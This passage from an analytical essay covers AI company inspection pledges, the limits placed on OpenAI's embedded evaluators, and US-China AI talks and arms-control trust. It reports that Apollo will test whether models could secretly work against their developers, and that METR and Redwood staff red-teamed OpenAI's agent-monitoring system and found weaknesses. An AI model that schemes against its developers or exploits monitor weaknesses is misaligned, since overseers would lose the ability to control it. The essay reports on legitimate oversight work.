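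### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals will have made inspection less useful, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

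On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

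The terms for Apollo are the best documented. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

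OpenAI also decides whom the assessors may talk to. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

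Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the restrictions largely agrees with NPR's and with Apollo's own terms.

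Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right for this first phase, because assessors can talk only to approved staff and do not see the company's messages, which is much less access than an employee would normally have. OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and it has a better claim to be keeping those. Altman never gave a date or defined "employee-like", so OpenAI can still describe the gap as unfinished work.

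### What a competitor learns

METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives at either company might believe METR even if they distrust the other company, so the pledges have produced something like the shared inspector in many treaty proposals.

However, METR reports on the risks of models and the quality of safeguards, not on whether a company has slowed down. To check a slowdown, a competitor would want to know how much computing power the company was using and for what. Anthropic says it cannot share some compute and training information publicly because it is commercially sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access could perhaps confirm that a company had stayed under an agreed compute ceiling without publishing the figures, much as the sensor in the INF talks was meant to protect missile designs. So far neither company has promised such a ceiling.

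Inspectors with good access can still have too much material to review themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A narrower inspection in October went better. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, well before either company's pledge.

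### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Governments have promised less than companies. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI a few days later. In September, according to Axios, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

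An incident channel, which lets one government warn the other, is close to the back channel that RAND's participants wanted in Robot Insurgency. It does not let either government inspect a data centre, cap a training run or monitor the other's research, and Bessent did not mention these measures when he described the talks.

Some American experts want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI development in return for modest constraints on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue against this in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026). They want specialists from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the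 other had agreed to. The two governments might agree on red lines later, once there was some trust.

Their model is a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that rule for its own reasons, so neither had to rely on the other's word. Talks on this model largely avoid the question of whether an offer is a trick, but what they can achieve is limited, because a country that would rather race than hold back alone will not stop racing after an exchange of best practices.

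Technical talks could still help indirectly, because specialists comparing their tests might catch a danger that one side had missed, as the American companies did in "Optimal China".

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution able to carry out a serious agreement. CAISI, the American centre with the most experience of testing advanced models, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating such models. A president who offered joint testing could therefore have trouble saying who would do it. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a mixture of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty.

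American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the channel did not continue under the next US administration. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade and politics. Asia Society thinks generalists ran the American side too. Agreements in Intelligence Rising were also often lost after an election.

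Access to models is another source of tension. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and shared it with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, for use in defending themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Any offer to let Chinese inspectors test the best American systems would first have to overcome that policy.

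### Whether Beijing's proposals are a trap

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presented a global action plan for governing AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg give the most direct argument that such proposals are deceptive, saying China wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China gains if everyone slows down because it is behind in models and chips.

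As historical evidence, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany, which violated the Versailles Treaty without facing consequences, and the Soviet Union, which had a very poor record of keeping arms control agreements. They add that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. Another reason for caution is that a Chinese researcher who reported a secret project would have much less legal protection than an American one.

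But one of their two reasons for Chinese interest in a deal is weaker evidence of bad faith than the other. A country that is behind would also benefit from an agreement that both sides kept, so it could honestly want to slow the race. The Chinese proposals, as the article describes them, concern international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and include no promise to limit Chinese AI development. They fit the suspicion that Beijing wants to write the rules and gain access to foreign technology better than the suspicion that it would secretly break a cap.

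The article also argues that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (The authors disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.) This is mostly true of weights and talent but overstated for computing power, because inspectors can count chips. The article's own alternative, strict export controls, also depends on knowing where chips go. The smuggling it describes, and the renting of restricted chips by Chinese customers through cloud services, weaken export controls just as they would weaken a compute cap.

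Chinese officials have voiced a similar suspicion, most plainly about nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration pressed China to join arms control talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The United States had more than ten times as many warheads. A freeze would have preserved that lead, and transparency measures would have exposed China's smaller arsenal to the United States.

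Li warned at the 2025 conference that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The complaint was about access rather than a cap, but it suggests how Beijing might read an American proposal to stop at current levels. MacCarthy and Schonander expect a similar reaction if Washington used the talks to discourage China from releasing its models openly. They think Beijing would see this as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry.

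How much of an American lead an AI limit would preserve depends on what it limits. Suppose the United States has ten million advanced chips and China has two million (invented figures). A freeze on chip stocks would keep the ratio at five to one for as long as it lasted. A common ceiling on the size of any training run, like the one in the MIRI draft, would prevent both countries from doing the largest runs. It would constrain the United States more, because the United States could otherwise train much bigger models. Beijing would therefore have better reason to trust an offer of a ceiling than an offer of a freeze, but Washington would find the ceiling harder to offer.
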